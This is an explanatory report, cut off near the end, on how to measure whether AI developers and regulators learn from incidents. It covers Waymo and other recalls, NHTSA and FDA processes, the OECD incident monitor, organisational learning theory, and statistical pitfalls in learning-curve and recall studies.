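# Measuring how fast regulators and firms learn from AI incidents

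## AI incidents, recalls and the bodies that act on them

After an AI system fails, the firm that made it may change the software, a regulator may investigate, and a government may rewrite a rule. Outsiders can often see some of these responses, but it is much harder for them to tell whether anyone learned from the failure.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled almost 4,000 cars in June 2026 because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November it filed another recall after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, as Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The company's first response may have failed, or the cars may have entered the same sort of place in a different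 way. A count of recalls does not separate these possibilities, and a firm that learns quickly may well file more recalls than one that learns slowly.

Anyone measuring learning must therefore use records that others keep for other purposes. Three bodies keep records good enough to attempt this. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical device recalls. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards for its member countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents drawn from news reports.

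### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's vocabulary. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights, certain legal rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), property, communities or the environment. An incident is "serious" if, for example, somebody dies, and a "disaster" if it disrupts a whole community or society.

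This broad definition of an incident covers misuse as well as malfunction, psychological as well as physical injury, and harm that a developer does before releasing anything, such as infringing copyright while training a model. A robotaxi that hits a cyclist and a model that infringes an author's copyright each count as one incident, so a raw tally combines problems that no single repair could address.

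An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda include near misses, which they describe as "events that could have led to an AI incident". The category also includes standing risks that may never lead to an incident. Grouping the two is a little awkward for studying learning, because a near miss actually happened and gives a firm much of the evidence that an incident would, without the injury.

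Waymo's entries into closed lanes look like near misses in this sense. The company reported no collisions or injuries from them, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online register of AI cases. Waymo still recalled the cars, because US vehicle law bases recalls on risk, even when no harm has occurred.

### What a recall is

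The legal meaning of a recall is broader than the everyday one, in which the product goes back to the maker. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that learns of a vehicle defect and decides in good faith that it bears on safety must notify the government and the vehicle's owners, purchasers and dealers. A defect bears on safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. The manufacturer must then provide a free remedy, and section 30120 lets it choose between repairing the vehicle, replacing it and refunding the price less depreciation.

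A software update sent over the air can be a recall remedy, because the vehicle doesn't have to be brought in. In September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that improved their detection of emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA (2021) wrote to the company on 12 October to remind it of its duty to notify. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021), the agency's position is that manufacturers must file a recall notice with any update that mitigates a safety defect.

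For outsiders, the valuable part of a recall is the notice, which has to explain how and when the manufacturer found the defect, which vehicles have it, what risk it poses and how the firm plans to fix it. A firm that repairs the same fault without announcing it may have learned just as much, but it leaves no such record. A recall and an ordinary software release can consist of the same code, so the number of software recalls depends partly on how firms classify their updates.

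A recall can begin before the repair exists. If parts or code are not ready within 60 days, the manufacturer writes to owners once to warn them and again when the remedy is available. In the meantime, it may use an interim remedy, which restricts use to limit the harm. In November 2026, Waymo had no final fix for the closed-lane fault, so it kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy, as Hale reports. This reduced the risk of injury while the fault remained in the software.

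Even this simple measure is hard to credit to one party. Days before the filing, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record. The cars' absence from the freeway alone therefore doesn't show whether Waymo had learned from what happened or was following an order.

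### NHTSA and its investigations

NHTSA, part of the US Department of Transportation, looks for unsafe vehicles and manages recalls through its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI). The office had more than 90 staff in 2020, when the agency described its methods in *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls*. The office reads over 6,000 consumer complaints a month. It also receives regular reports from manufacturers on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and faults in the field, and it follows the press, lawsuits and foreign recalls. Investigators rate each possible defect by how badly it could hurt someone and how often it has occurred, and the rating helps them decide whether to open a formal investigation.

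Three kinds of investigation matter most for tracing what happened after a failure. The definitions below follow the glossary in a 2023 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*.

- A preliminary evaluation is usually the opening step. ODI asks the manufacturer for data on a possible defect and judges whether there is a pattern.
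- An engineering analysis is longer and goes deeper, with vehicle tests, surveys and further requests for information, sometimes to rival manufacturers.
- A recall query comes after a recall. ODI asks whether the recall covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy was adequate.

The office also handles petitions from the public and has separate procedures for checking that manufacturers file recalls and routine reports properly and on time.

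One case from the audit involved Ford Super Duty trucks whose power tailgates could open while the trucks were moving. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, then closed it after Ford recalled the trucks. ODI later opened a recall query to re-examine the defect and Ford's remedy for it, so the recall alone was not enough to record the problem as fixed.

A recall query is the closest thing the system has to an official test of whether a correction worked. On 6 November 2026, ODI opened one into a software recall that Waymo had carried out a year earlier, after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That is a bad sign for the fix, but how bad depends on how much the cars drove before and after deployment.

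In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but conducted only 88 formal investigations. NHTSA says this is because manufacturers often agree to a recall in informal talks before it opens an investigation. If so, a count of investigations misses much of the regulator's influence. The Inspector General's office adds that ODI measures its success partly by the number of vehicles recalled each year. That number rises when the agency catches more defects, but also when manufacturers make more of them.

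### The FDA and medical devices

The FDA oversees more than 190,000 distinct medical devices, from surgical masks to pacemakers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FDA's recall process in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). A device recall is the removal or correction of a marketed product that, in the FDA's view, breaks the laws it enforces and would justify legal action. A recalled device can therefore stay in the hospital, and the recall may consist only of a software patch.

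The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the danger of the fault:

- Class I: use of the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. One example is a heart pump whose catheter pierced the wall of the left ventricle.
- Class II: the harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. Joint implants in defective packaging, which let the parts oxidise, fell into this class.
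- Class III: harm is unlikely, as when a label carries the wrong expiry date.

The FDA also sorts the devices themselves into classes I to III, but on that scale, unlike the one for recalls, class III is the riskiest. Of the 3,934 recalls that firms began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 9 percent were class I, 88 percent class II and 3 percent class III. These figures cover all medical devices, including those without AI, so they describe the recall system in general rather than the record of AI devices within it.

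The agency's other large source is its collection of adverse event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and patients and doctors may report voluntarily. The FDA receives 2 to 4 million reports a year and publishes redacted versions in a database called MAUDE. Because the FDA relies on others to report, a device with no reports in MAUDE may be safe, or its manufacturer may not be reporting problems. In 2023, an FDA inspector found that a company had not reported burns caused by its warming blankets, although the law required it to.

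### Who starts a recall, and who can order one

Manufacturers start almost all medical device recalls. In five years of GAO data, firms found the problem themselves in 3,788 of the 3,934 recalls. The FDA found it in 145, formally requested a recall in one, and ordered none. The FDA has had the power to order device recalls since 1990 and has used it four times, most recently in 1992. Before ordering a recall, the agency must tell the firm to stop distributing the device and to warn its users, and then offer the firm a hearing. When a manufacturer starts a recall, FDA officials can recommend changes to the firm's plan but say they have no authority to impose them.

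For vehicles, the Secretary of Transportation has the power to order recalls and acts through NHTSA. The agency makes and publishes an initial decision that a defect exists, then hears from the manufacturer and other interested parties. If the final decision goes against the manufacturer, the Secretary has no discretion under the U.S. Code and "shall order" notice and a remedy. The Justice Department can also sue to compel a recall. Manufacturers usually file a recall before there is an order or a lawsuit. When they do so at NHTSA's urging, during or after an investigation, the agency calls this an "influenced recall".

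"Voluntary" can describe both a firm that found its own fault and reported it the same week and a firm that gave in after months of questions from investigators. The FDA's figures do record who noticed the problem, and the 96 percent for manufacturers suggests that firms usually notice it themselves. The figures can't show how many faults neither firms nor the FDA has noticed.

### The OECD monitor

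The OECD collects news reports for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor but, as it explains in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, does not verify them. The OECD cannot investigate a firm, order a repair or close a case. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) list 29 items that an incident report might contain and leave each country to decide how to respond. The item covering actions taken after the incident is optional.

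The monitor's scope is any country and any use of AI, including uses that have no recall system. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a woman who paid 830,000 euros to fraudsters after deepfake videos convinced her that she was in touch with Brad Pitt. NHTSA and the FDA don't handle such cases, and it is not obvious what anyone would recall.

### From incident to closed case

Where a recall system does exist, a case that runs its full course passes through roughly these steps, and most of them leave a date in somebody's records:

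1. An incident or near miss occurs.
2. Someone reports it, to the manufacturer, the regulator or the press.
3. The regulator opens an investigation. Many cases skip this step.
4. The manufacturer decides that it has a safety problem and files a recall.
5. The manufacturer restricts use of the product, if the final remedy is not ready.
6. The remedy becomes available.
7. The remedy reaches the products in use.
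8. The regulator or the manufacturer treats the case as closed.
9. The regulator reopens the question, for instance with a recall query.

Closure is the step that needs the most care. FDA staff mark a device recall "completed" based on what the manufacturer reports, and "terminate" it later, when they are satisfied that the firm made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. Vehicle manufacturers send NHTSA regular reports on their recall campaigns, including the share of vehicles repaired, but no federal law makes an owner bring the car in. These checks mostly cover whether the repair reached the product, and it can take years to learn whether the failures stopped. In 2022 the maker of a silicone breathing tube issued a safety notice after reports that the tube could block patients' airways, and the FDA classified the recall as class I. The firm announced updated instructions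 for use in January 2024. That July it told customers to stop using the tube altogether; GAO notes that 77 complaints were on record by then.

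## What it means for an institution to learn

The maker of the silicone breathing tube responded at least three times, but whether it learned anything depends partly on what counts as learning.

Institutional learning, in the sense that matters for safety, is a lasting change in how a firm or regulator acts, caused by an incident, that makes similar incidents rarer or less harmful than they would have been. This definition has four conditions:

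1. The incident caused the change. Without it, the institution would have carried on as before, or changed later.
2. The change lowers the risk of similar incidents. The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, so incidents can become more numerous while a firm learns, if people use its product much more.
3. The change reaches beyond the single case, to other products or places where the same thing could go wrong.
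4. The change outlasts the people involved.

Staff turnover threatens institutional learning. Argyris and Schon, in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, describe lessons that exist only in the minds of a few "carriers" and disappear when those people leave. They think this happens often in research firms, design offices and software companies, and many AI developers are firms of this kind. A software fix remains after its author leaves, but the reason for it may be lost, and a later engineer who sees no purpose in a safety check may delete it.

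Other definitions are broader. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, define learning as "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior", where routines include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. By this definition, an organisation that draws the wrong inference has still learned. Argyris and Schon cite an even broader definition from the management scholar Huber, by which an organisation has learned if some part of it has acquired information and can use it. Bahr, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich, uses "regulatory learning" partly to mean borrowing rules from other jurisdictions, which can happen without an incident. California, for example, drew on the EU's AI Act for SB 53, its law on frontier AI.

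The stricter definition suits anyone who wants to know whether fewer people get hurt. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the change, so any finding that an institution learned is an estimate.

### Response, compliance and technical improvement

A response is anything done after an incident, whether or not it has an effect. Some studies count responses, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) has a category for denial and defensive actions alongside those for investigation and compensation.

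Even a thorough investigation counts only as a response, not as learning, until something changes. Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, observes that people often say "learning from incidents" when they mean only identifying the lessons. Her model of learning has five phases: acquiring information, investigating, planning interventions, intervening, and evaluating the result. When she and her colleagues applied it in a survey and three case studies, they found the bottlenecks mainly in planning and evaluation, so many organisations made little use of what their investigators had found. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, likewise say that collecting AI incident data does not by itself reduce risk.

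Compliance means doing what a rule or order requires. When a firm complies with a rule that came out of someone else's accident, the regulator may have learned and the firm only obeyed. If California lifted its freeway ban on Waymo before the software fix was ready, whether Waymo stayed off the freeway would help show whether it had learned, because a company that was only complying would have no reason of its own to stay off.

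General technical improvements can lower the failure rate even if no incident prompted them. Firms buy better sensors and train better models for commercial reasons. A robotaxi with a newer vision system may miss fewer road closures even if none of its engineers read a report about a missed closure. The public is safer, which matters most, but the improvement is not evidence that the firm can learn from its failures.

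### Single-loop, double-loop and superstitious learning

Argyris and Schon distinguish learning that leaves an organisation's values alone from learning that changes them. In single-loop learning, people detect an error and adjust their methods to meet the same goals. For example, inspectors find a defective product and engineers change the specifications to correct the defect. In double-loop learning, people also revise the goals or standards by which they judge success. They take the distinction from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and illustrate it with a thermostat. Opening a valve to hold the temperature at its setting is single-loop learning, and changing the setting is double-loop learning.

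Their longer example is a chemical firm that set up a research division in order to grow. The division invented technologies that would have taken the company out of intermediate materials and into consumer products, a business it did not know. Managers wanted both growth and predictable operations, and making the research division more efficient made the conflict worse. Argyris and Schon would call it double-loop learning if the managers worked out why they held each goal and then reset their priorities, but would not call it learning if one faction simply outvoted the other.

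A robotaxi firm would be engaging in single-loop learning if it taught its software to recognise one more kind of barrier, and in double-loop learning if it reconsidered how much evidence it needs before sending cars onto a new type of road.

ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European safety association, describes single-loop learning as improving only the specific situation involved in the incident. This definition is narrower than the original idea. A firm can apply a fix to every product it sells without questioning its goals, so single-loop learning can meet all four conditions. Double-loop learning is not always better, because the new values may be worse than the old ones.

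In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) apply the distinction to companies that run AI systems on written procedures. They argue that such companies often record a lesson as another prohibition or guardrail. In their example, a policy requires the AI to empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution, which aggravates a customer who only wants to know the size of a refund. Li and Zhao would have the company conclude that the system misjudged what the customer needed, rather than that empathy was wrong. That conclusion provides something to check in the next conversation.

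Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned but have misunderstood which actions led to which outcomes. Argyris and Schon give the example of managers who credit a new policy for a rise in profits that an improving market caused. The risk is greatest when results would look much the same whatever the organisation did. Levitt and March note that almost any routine seems to succeed in very good times. Safety measures are hard to judge for the same reason when accidents are rare. Most years pass without one, so nearly any measure adopted after the last accident will seem to have worked.

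### Firm, regulator and industry

A firm, a regulator or a whole industry can learn from an incident, and any of them can learn while the others don't. A firm learns by changing its designs, its tests or its decisions about what to release. A regulator learns by changing its rules, what it investigates or what it asks manufacturers to report, so some of its learning never appears in a rulebook. For example, if NHTSA began checking software remedies sooner because of the school-bus incidents, it would have learned something whether or not Waymo had.

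An industry learns when a lesson from one firm changes what other firms do. Levitt and March describe lessons spreading through rules issued by a government agency or trade association, through employees and consultants who carry practices between firms, and through experts and trade publications. Lessons often fail to spread in these ways. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had precursors at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974 and at the Davis-Besse plant in the United States in 1977, according to ESReDA. Hydrogen explosions wrecked buildings at Fukushima in 2011, although most American and European plants had installed equipment years earlier that removes hydrogen before it can explode.

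Firms may also copy selectively. *Success and failure in behavioral learning*, an NYU Stern lecture slide, summarises a 1997 study by Haunschild and Miner as finding that firms imitate behaviour that led to success but do not avoid behaviour that led to failure. Competition is another obstacle, because a firm that shares a technical secret can lose its advantage. An industry's record can also improve without any surviving firm having learned, because its most dangerous firm closed. Organisation theorists call this selection.

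### Five hard cases

Suppose a developer successfully fixes a bug within a day, and months later the same bug appears in another of its products. The team that fixed the first product may have learned, but the firm did not, because the fix did not reach beyond that one case. Incident records can easily hide this failure to learn. A database that merges the two events loses the recurrence, and one that files them under separate products may make them look unrelated. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

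A regulator might issue a rule six months after a fatal accident, using a draft that its staff wrote two years earlier. The accident may have supplied political support for the rule, but it did not supply the content. If the rule would otherwise have arrived three years later, the learning attributable to the accident is those three years of extra protection. If staff wrote the draft because of earlier accidents, the regulator learned from those, but slowly. Measuring from the latest accident would give a lag of six months and greatly overstate how fast the regulator learned.

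Incidents also stop when a firm withdraws the product, whether or not the firm learned anything. Once nobody uses the product, there is no failure rate to calculate. A firm that withdraws a product because of poor sales hasn't learned from the incident. If the incident prompted the withdrawal, harm does fall, but the evidence of learning comes later, when the firm tests its next product for the same fault or decides not to build that product.

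The most awkward case for the definition is an inquiry that rightly changes nothing. Investigators may find that the precautions were sensible and the accident was bad luck. Huber would call this learning, because the organisation now has information it lacked. Under the stricter definition it isn't learning, because the institution's conduct didn't change, but it isn't a failure to learn either. The exception is an inquiry that stopped managers from scrapping a good safeguard, since it did alter what the institution went on to do. Levitt and March warn that frequent changes can produce random drift, because each change alters the situation before anyone has understood it. An index that rewarded change would give a lower score to an institution whose inquiry correctly found nothing to change.

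The fifth case is a strict rule adopted after one vivid, rare accident. People overestimate the probability of recent and striking events, as Levitt and March note, and they tend to assume that a big effect had a big cause. Haste makes this worse. According to OSHwiki, an occupational safety encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, organisations sometimes choose suboptimal measures because they have limited time after an incident. The accident plainly caused the rule, and the rule may be broad and permanent. If it makes that kind of accident rarer, the regulator has learned, even if the rule's burdens far outweigh its benefits. It may also take decades to find out whether the rule worked.

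### From "it changed" to "it learned"

News reports and official statements often move straight from a change to a lesson. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. After the incident, the institution changed what it does.
2. The incident caused the change.
3. The change lowers the risk of similar incidents.
4. The change applies beyond the case that prompted it.
5. The change will survive the departure of the people who made it.
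6. So the institution learned.

The argument is valid, but usually only the claim that something changed is backed by evidence, and even that can be wrong. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that "lessons learned" reports often exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something. ESReDA cites a study of Swedish railways by Cedergren, who found that almost one in five recommendations from the accident investigation board led to no corrective action. Some recipients thought the action was outside their mandate, and some recommendations were too vague to follow. Most recommendations did lead to some action, so a published report is still weak evidence of change.

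An incident may not have caused the change that followed it, because people keep policies ready and wait for an occasion to push them. A brief on The Society Pages, a social science site, describes how Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to press for an invasion of Iraq, which had no part in them. One could still argue that a narrow fix probably did come from the incident if it closely matches the failure and was made within weeks. That seems right for many software recalls, where the manufacturer must also explain how it found the defect, but the argument is much less convincing for a broad reform.

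It is hardest to establish whether the change lowers risk. After the same attacks, the US government moved its disaster agency, FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well and gave little reason for the move. He thinks the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to deal with natural disasters. The size of that effect is uncertain, since he dates FEMA's decline to before the attacks. Institutions often don't check whether a change has worked. ESReDA notes that a negative evaluation can look like criticism of the manager who approved the measure, and that other changes made at the same time obscure its effect.

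A fix may address only the case that prompted it because investigators stopped at the direct cause. For example, they may recommend retraining an operator when the underlying problem was an inadequate maintenance budget or pressure to keep production going. Operators at other sites then continue to work under the same conditions.

What an institution learns does not always last, and NASA is the standard example. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the disaster partly to a habit of treating deviations from the design as normal once they had caused no harm. In 2003, Columbia broke up after foam from its fuel tank damaged its heat shield. Earlier flights had also shed foam, and NASA had come to regard this as normal. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, simulate an organisation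 whose attention to safety rises after a serious error and then declines, causing it to lose knowledge. The model uses no new data, so it helps explain how such forgetting could happen but not how common or how fast it is.

### What each measure can show

Researchers can test these claims with four measures: the learning curve, which relates the failure rate to cumulative experience; the time from incident to remedy; the number of repeat incidents; and changes to rules. Each measure provides evidence about only some of the conditions.

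| Measure | Incident caused the change | Change lowers risk | Reaches beyond the case | Outlasts the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | No; general technical improvement looks the same | Partly; shows a falling failure rate but not the reason | Yes, if the data cover all of a firm's products | Partly, if the data span many years |
| Time to remedy | Partly, if the filing links the remedy to the incident | No; a fast remedy may not work | No | No |
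| Repeat incidents | No | Partly, if exposure is known; other causes can also reduce repeats | Yes, if the count includes other products | Yes, if the count continues after staff have changed |
| Rule changes | Partly, if the regulator cites the incident and no earlier draft exists | No | Yes, on paper | Partly; a rule can stay in force while enforcement lapses |

Repeat incidents, measured against exposure, come closest to what the definition describes, but the count is available only late and doesn't identify the cause of an improvement. Time to remedy is available much sooner but is the least informative. None of the four measures can establish causation alone, so an evaluator also needs the recall notice, the dated drafts of the rule, and any record of what the firm had already planned to change.

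## The learning curve and its statistical problems

Of the four measures, the learning curve comes closest to putting a single number on speed. The aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright set it out in 1936 for the cost of aircraft: the more planes a manufacturer had built, the less each new one cost. For safety, a failure rate takes the place of the cost:

y = a · x^(−b)

Here y is the failure rate, such as incidents per million miles, and x is cumulative experience, such as all the miles a firm's cars have driven so far. The constant a is the failure rate when x equals 1, and b sets how steeply the rate falls. When experience doubles, the failure rate becomes

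a · (2x)^(−b) = 2^(−b) · y

so every doubling multiplies the rate by the same factor, 2^(−b), however much experience the firm already has. The learning rate is the share of failures that disappears with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b).

Suppose a robotaxi firm has 10 failures per million miles when its cars have driven 1 million miles in total, and 8 when they have driven 2 million. Then 2^(−b) is 0.8, b is about 0.32 and the learning rate is 20 percent. If the firm stays on this curve, its failure rate will fall to 6.4 per million miles at 4 million miles and about 5.1 at 8 million. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log y = log a − b · log x, and researchers usually estimate b by fitting that line to the data.

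A firm on this curve can have more incidents every year. If its mileage doubles annually, its failure rate falls by 20 percent a year, but its number of failures grows by 60 percent, since 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. At that growth in mileage, the number of failures falls only if the learning rate is above 50 percent.

The estimated learning rate also depends on where the count of experience begins. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces figures in which American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86. If the airline's cumulative departures grew eightfold, or three doublings, the learning rate was 46 percent. If they grew 32-fold, or five doublings, it was 31 percent. An analyst who starts counting in 1957 will find more doublings than one who starts at the airline's founding, and so a lower learning rate. AI developers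 face this problem with every new model, because it isn't obvious how much experience with the old one carries over.

Small incident counts also make learning rates hard to estimate. Suppose the robotaxi firm's rates came from 10 failures in one million miles and 8 in the next million. The best single guess would be a learning rate of 20 percent, but the usual 95 percent margin of error would run from a fall of about two-thirds in the failure rate to a doubling.

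### Studies that count past failures

An ordinary learning curve measures learning by doing. It can't show how much a firm improved by learning from accidents, by learning from routine operation, or by buying better equipment. Researchers who want to isolate learning from failure therefore measure experience by past failures, and test whether firms with more past failures have fewer later.

Haunschild and Sullivan studied US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Their outcome was the rate of accidents and lesser incidents, which averaged 4.07 per 100,000 departures. They counted each airline's events over the previous three years, giving full weight to the most recent year, two-thirds to the second and one-third to the third. This weighted count fitted the data better than a count of every event back to 1983, which suggests that old accidents lose their influence.

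One study mainly examined whether airlines learn more from accidents with varied causes. It sorted causes into 23 categories and computed an index, −Σ p · ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. The index is zero when all causes are of one type and rises as they spread over more types. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average.

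One airline executive gave an example of how an airline might learn more from two different accidents than from two similar ones. A pilot took off without de-icing and had an accident. Within a year, mechanics at the same airline forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated, but when the airline searched for a common factor, it found a culture that emphasized on-time departures. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might only have issued a reminder about ice.

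The number of past events mattered much less. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.2 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 5 percent of the average. When Haunschild and Sullivan added a measure of how varied an airline's events were, the effect of the number roughly halved and lost statistical significance. Airlines with many accidents also tend to have varied ones, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data.

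The benefit of variety appeared mainly in airlines that flew few types of plane. Airlines with mixed fleets improved instead as the whole industry flew more miles. They may have learned from their competitors, but regulation and technology were also improving over the same years.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied every recall from 1966 to 1999 by companies selling passenger cars in the United States. They compared recalls that carmakers began voluntarily with recalls that the government had pushed them into, and measured learning as a fall in later involuntary recalls. By this measure, carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attributed at least part of the gap to shallower learning after involuntary recalls, and found that the effect differed between carmakers with broad and narrow product ranges.

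Firms can also apply lessons from one product to another. Kretschmer and Glauber (2018), in *Learning from failure across products*, found that US carmakers learn across car models, and learn faster when the models share a technological platform or a plant. Severe failures that involved a supplier also increased this learning. Shared parts seem to make it easier to apply a lesson to other products. Many AI products share an underlying model, so their developers may have a similar advantage, but a fault in that model can affect all of those products at once.

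*Learning from Failures*, a study of 7,984 drug and medical device recalls by 108 listed US firms between 2000 and 2016, used the text of recall documents to separate design faults from process faults. A design fault suggests that the firm didn't know something, while a process fault is more like a slip by people who knew what to do. Firms learned more from design recalls, especially if they held many patents or had recently spent heavily on research. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because most software defects are design faults in the sense that every copy contains them. However, drug and device makers work quite differently from software makers.

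Firms seem to learn from food recalls, even though these result from production faults, such as contamination, rather than faulty design. In *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, Hall and Johnson-Hall (2017) studied 125 listed firms between 2004 and 2013 and found that firms became less likely to have another recall after failures of their own or of their suppliers. Recalls elsewhere in the industry had no significant effect by themselves, but they seemed to strengthen what a firm learned from its own failures.

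The effect of own and supplier failures also weakened as failures accumulated, perhaps because managers had more information than they could use. In *Learning from failure*, Ni, Borisov and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in carmakers' patents from 1980 to 2019. Recall-related patents rose with the frequency of recalls up to a point and then declined, which fits the idea that frequent recalls use up the money and engineers a firm needs to develop new technology. Patents don't measure safety directly, but both results suggest that no single value of b describes a firm in all circumstances.

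Studies disagree on the direction of the effect. Hall and Johnson-Hall list some studies in which recall experience lowers the chance of later recalls, including Thirumalai and Sinha's work on medical devices, and others in which it raises the chance. They cite Haunschild and Rhee for both findings.

### Random data that appear to show learning

Fieldwork makes learning from failure look much rarer than these studies do. Tucker and Edmondson watched hospital nurses deal with everyday problems and concluded that the hospitals were not learning from them. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, suspected that part of the disagreement came from the statistics. Researchers often estimate an equation of this form:

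chance of failure now = α + β₁ · (past successes) + β₂ · (past failures) + error

If β₂ is negative, each past failure makes another less likely, and researchers interpret this as learning from failure.

Bennett and Snyder tested the equation on random data. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, so there was nothing to learn. In their published example, six attempts failed, and the equation produced a statistically significant β₂ of −0.031. That would mean each past failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, even though the chance was only 1 percent to begin with. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and most runs gave significant results.

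One cause is called the induced slope. Suppose failures happen on attempts 100 and 180. Between them, the number of past failures stays at one while the number of past successes climbs, so the next failure comes when successes are at their highest. Every such stretch ends in a failure by definition. For any given number of past failures, more successes therefore always seem to lead to failure, and β₁ comes out positive. But the true failure rate is flat over the whole record, so β₂ has to come out negative to cancel the upward slope.

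The other cause is the "unit root problem", which econometricians have known about for decades. A chance run of failures stays in a running total for good, so the total wanders instead of returning to a typical level. The ordinary significance test assumes this doesn't happen, so researchers who apply the usual 5 percent cut-off to a running total will declare far more than 5 percent of chance results significant.

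Bennett and Snyder got much the same false result when they replaced past successes with the total number of attempts or with the age of the organisation. This matters for the recall studies, because a carmaker's cumulative production is close to a count of its attempts.

Their remedy is to count only failures, and only over a fixed number of recent attempts. On random data, this method correctly gave an average effect of zero. When they simulated firms whose chance of failure fell by one percentage point for each recent failure, it estimated a drop of one percentage point on average.

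They then compared the two methods on liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. The standard equation showed highly significant learning from failure, but the apparent learning was about twice as large when they replaced the real deaths with random ones. The corrected method showed no learning. After a death, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die, on a base of just over 1 percent, though the margin of error was wide. Earlier deaths had no clear association with the outcome.

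The transplant result is weak evidence about recalls. Centres averaged nearly nine days between transplants, so the ten previous operations that Bennett and Snyder examined span about three months. If an inquiry took a year and then changed how a centre selects donors, the effect would hardly show up in their results. Bennett and Snyder say that their results don't show an absence of learning or necessarily refute the earlier studies.

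### Regression to the mean

Measuring improvement from an unusually bad year is a simpler mistake that can create the same illusion, even without a regression equation. Suppose a carmaker averages 4 recalls a year and the number varies only by chance. If it has 8 recalls one year, the best forecast for the next is still 4, so the firm will probably seem to have improved by about 50 percent even though it has learned nothing.

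Bad years of this kind are common enough to mislead people. If recalls arrive independently at an average of 4 a year, a firm will have 8 or more in about one year out of twenty. Among 27 such firms, one or two will have that many in a typical year. Those firms will attract attention from the press and the regulator, and may dismiss their heads of quality. Nearly all of them will have fewer recalls the next year even if their average rate stays the same, so any intervention will appear to have worked.

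The usual correction is to compare each firm with its own average over many years instead of its worst year. This removes most of the illusion of improvement, although a little remains if the record is short, because the bad year is part of the average. A better comparison is with firms that had an equally bad year and faced no intervention, but there are few of them because regulators usually intervene after a year that bad.

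Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether regression to the mean could explain one of their results. Airlines with more single-cause accidents of a given type later had fewer of that type, but accidents with several causes showed no such pattern. They argue that regression to the mean should have affected both. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because single-cause accidents of one type are rarer than accidents in which that cause played some part, and chance has more influence on rare events.

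### What survives

The best evidence that firms learn from recalls comes from *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013). The study followed 27 makes of car in the United States from 1995 to 2011. It used year-to-year changes instead of running totals, which deals with the unit root problem and removes any permanent difference between makes. Besides recalls, its outcomes included the faults that owners reported in the first 90 days and the injuries that official data attributed to vehicle defects.

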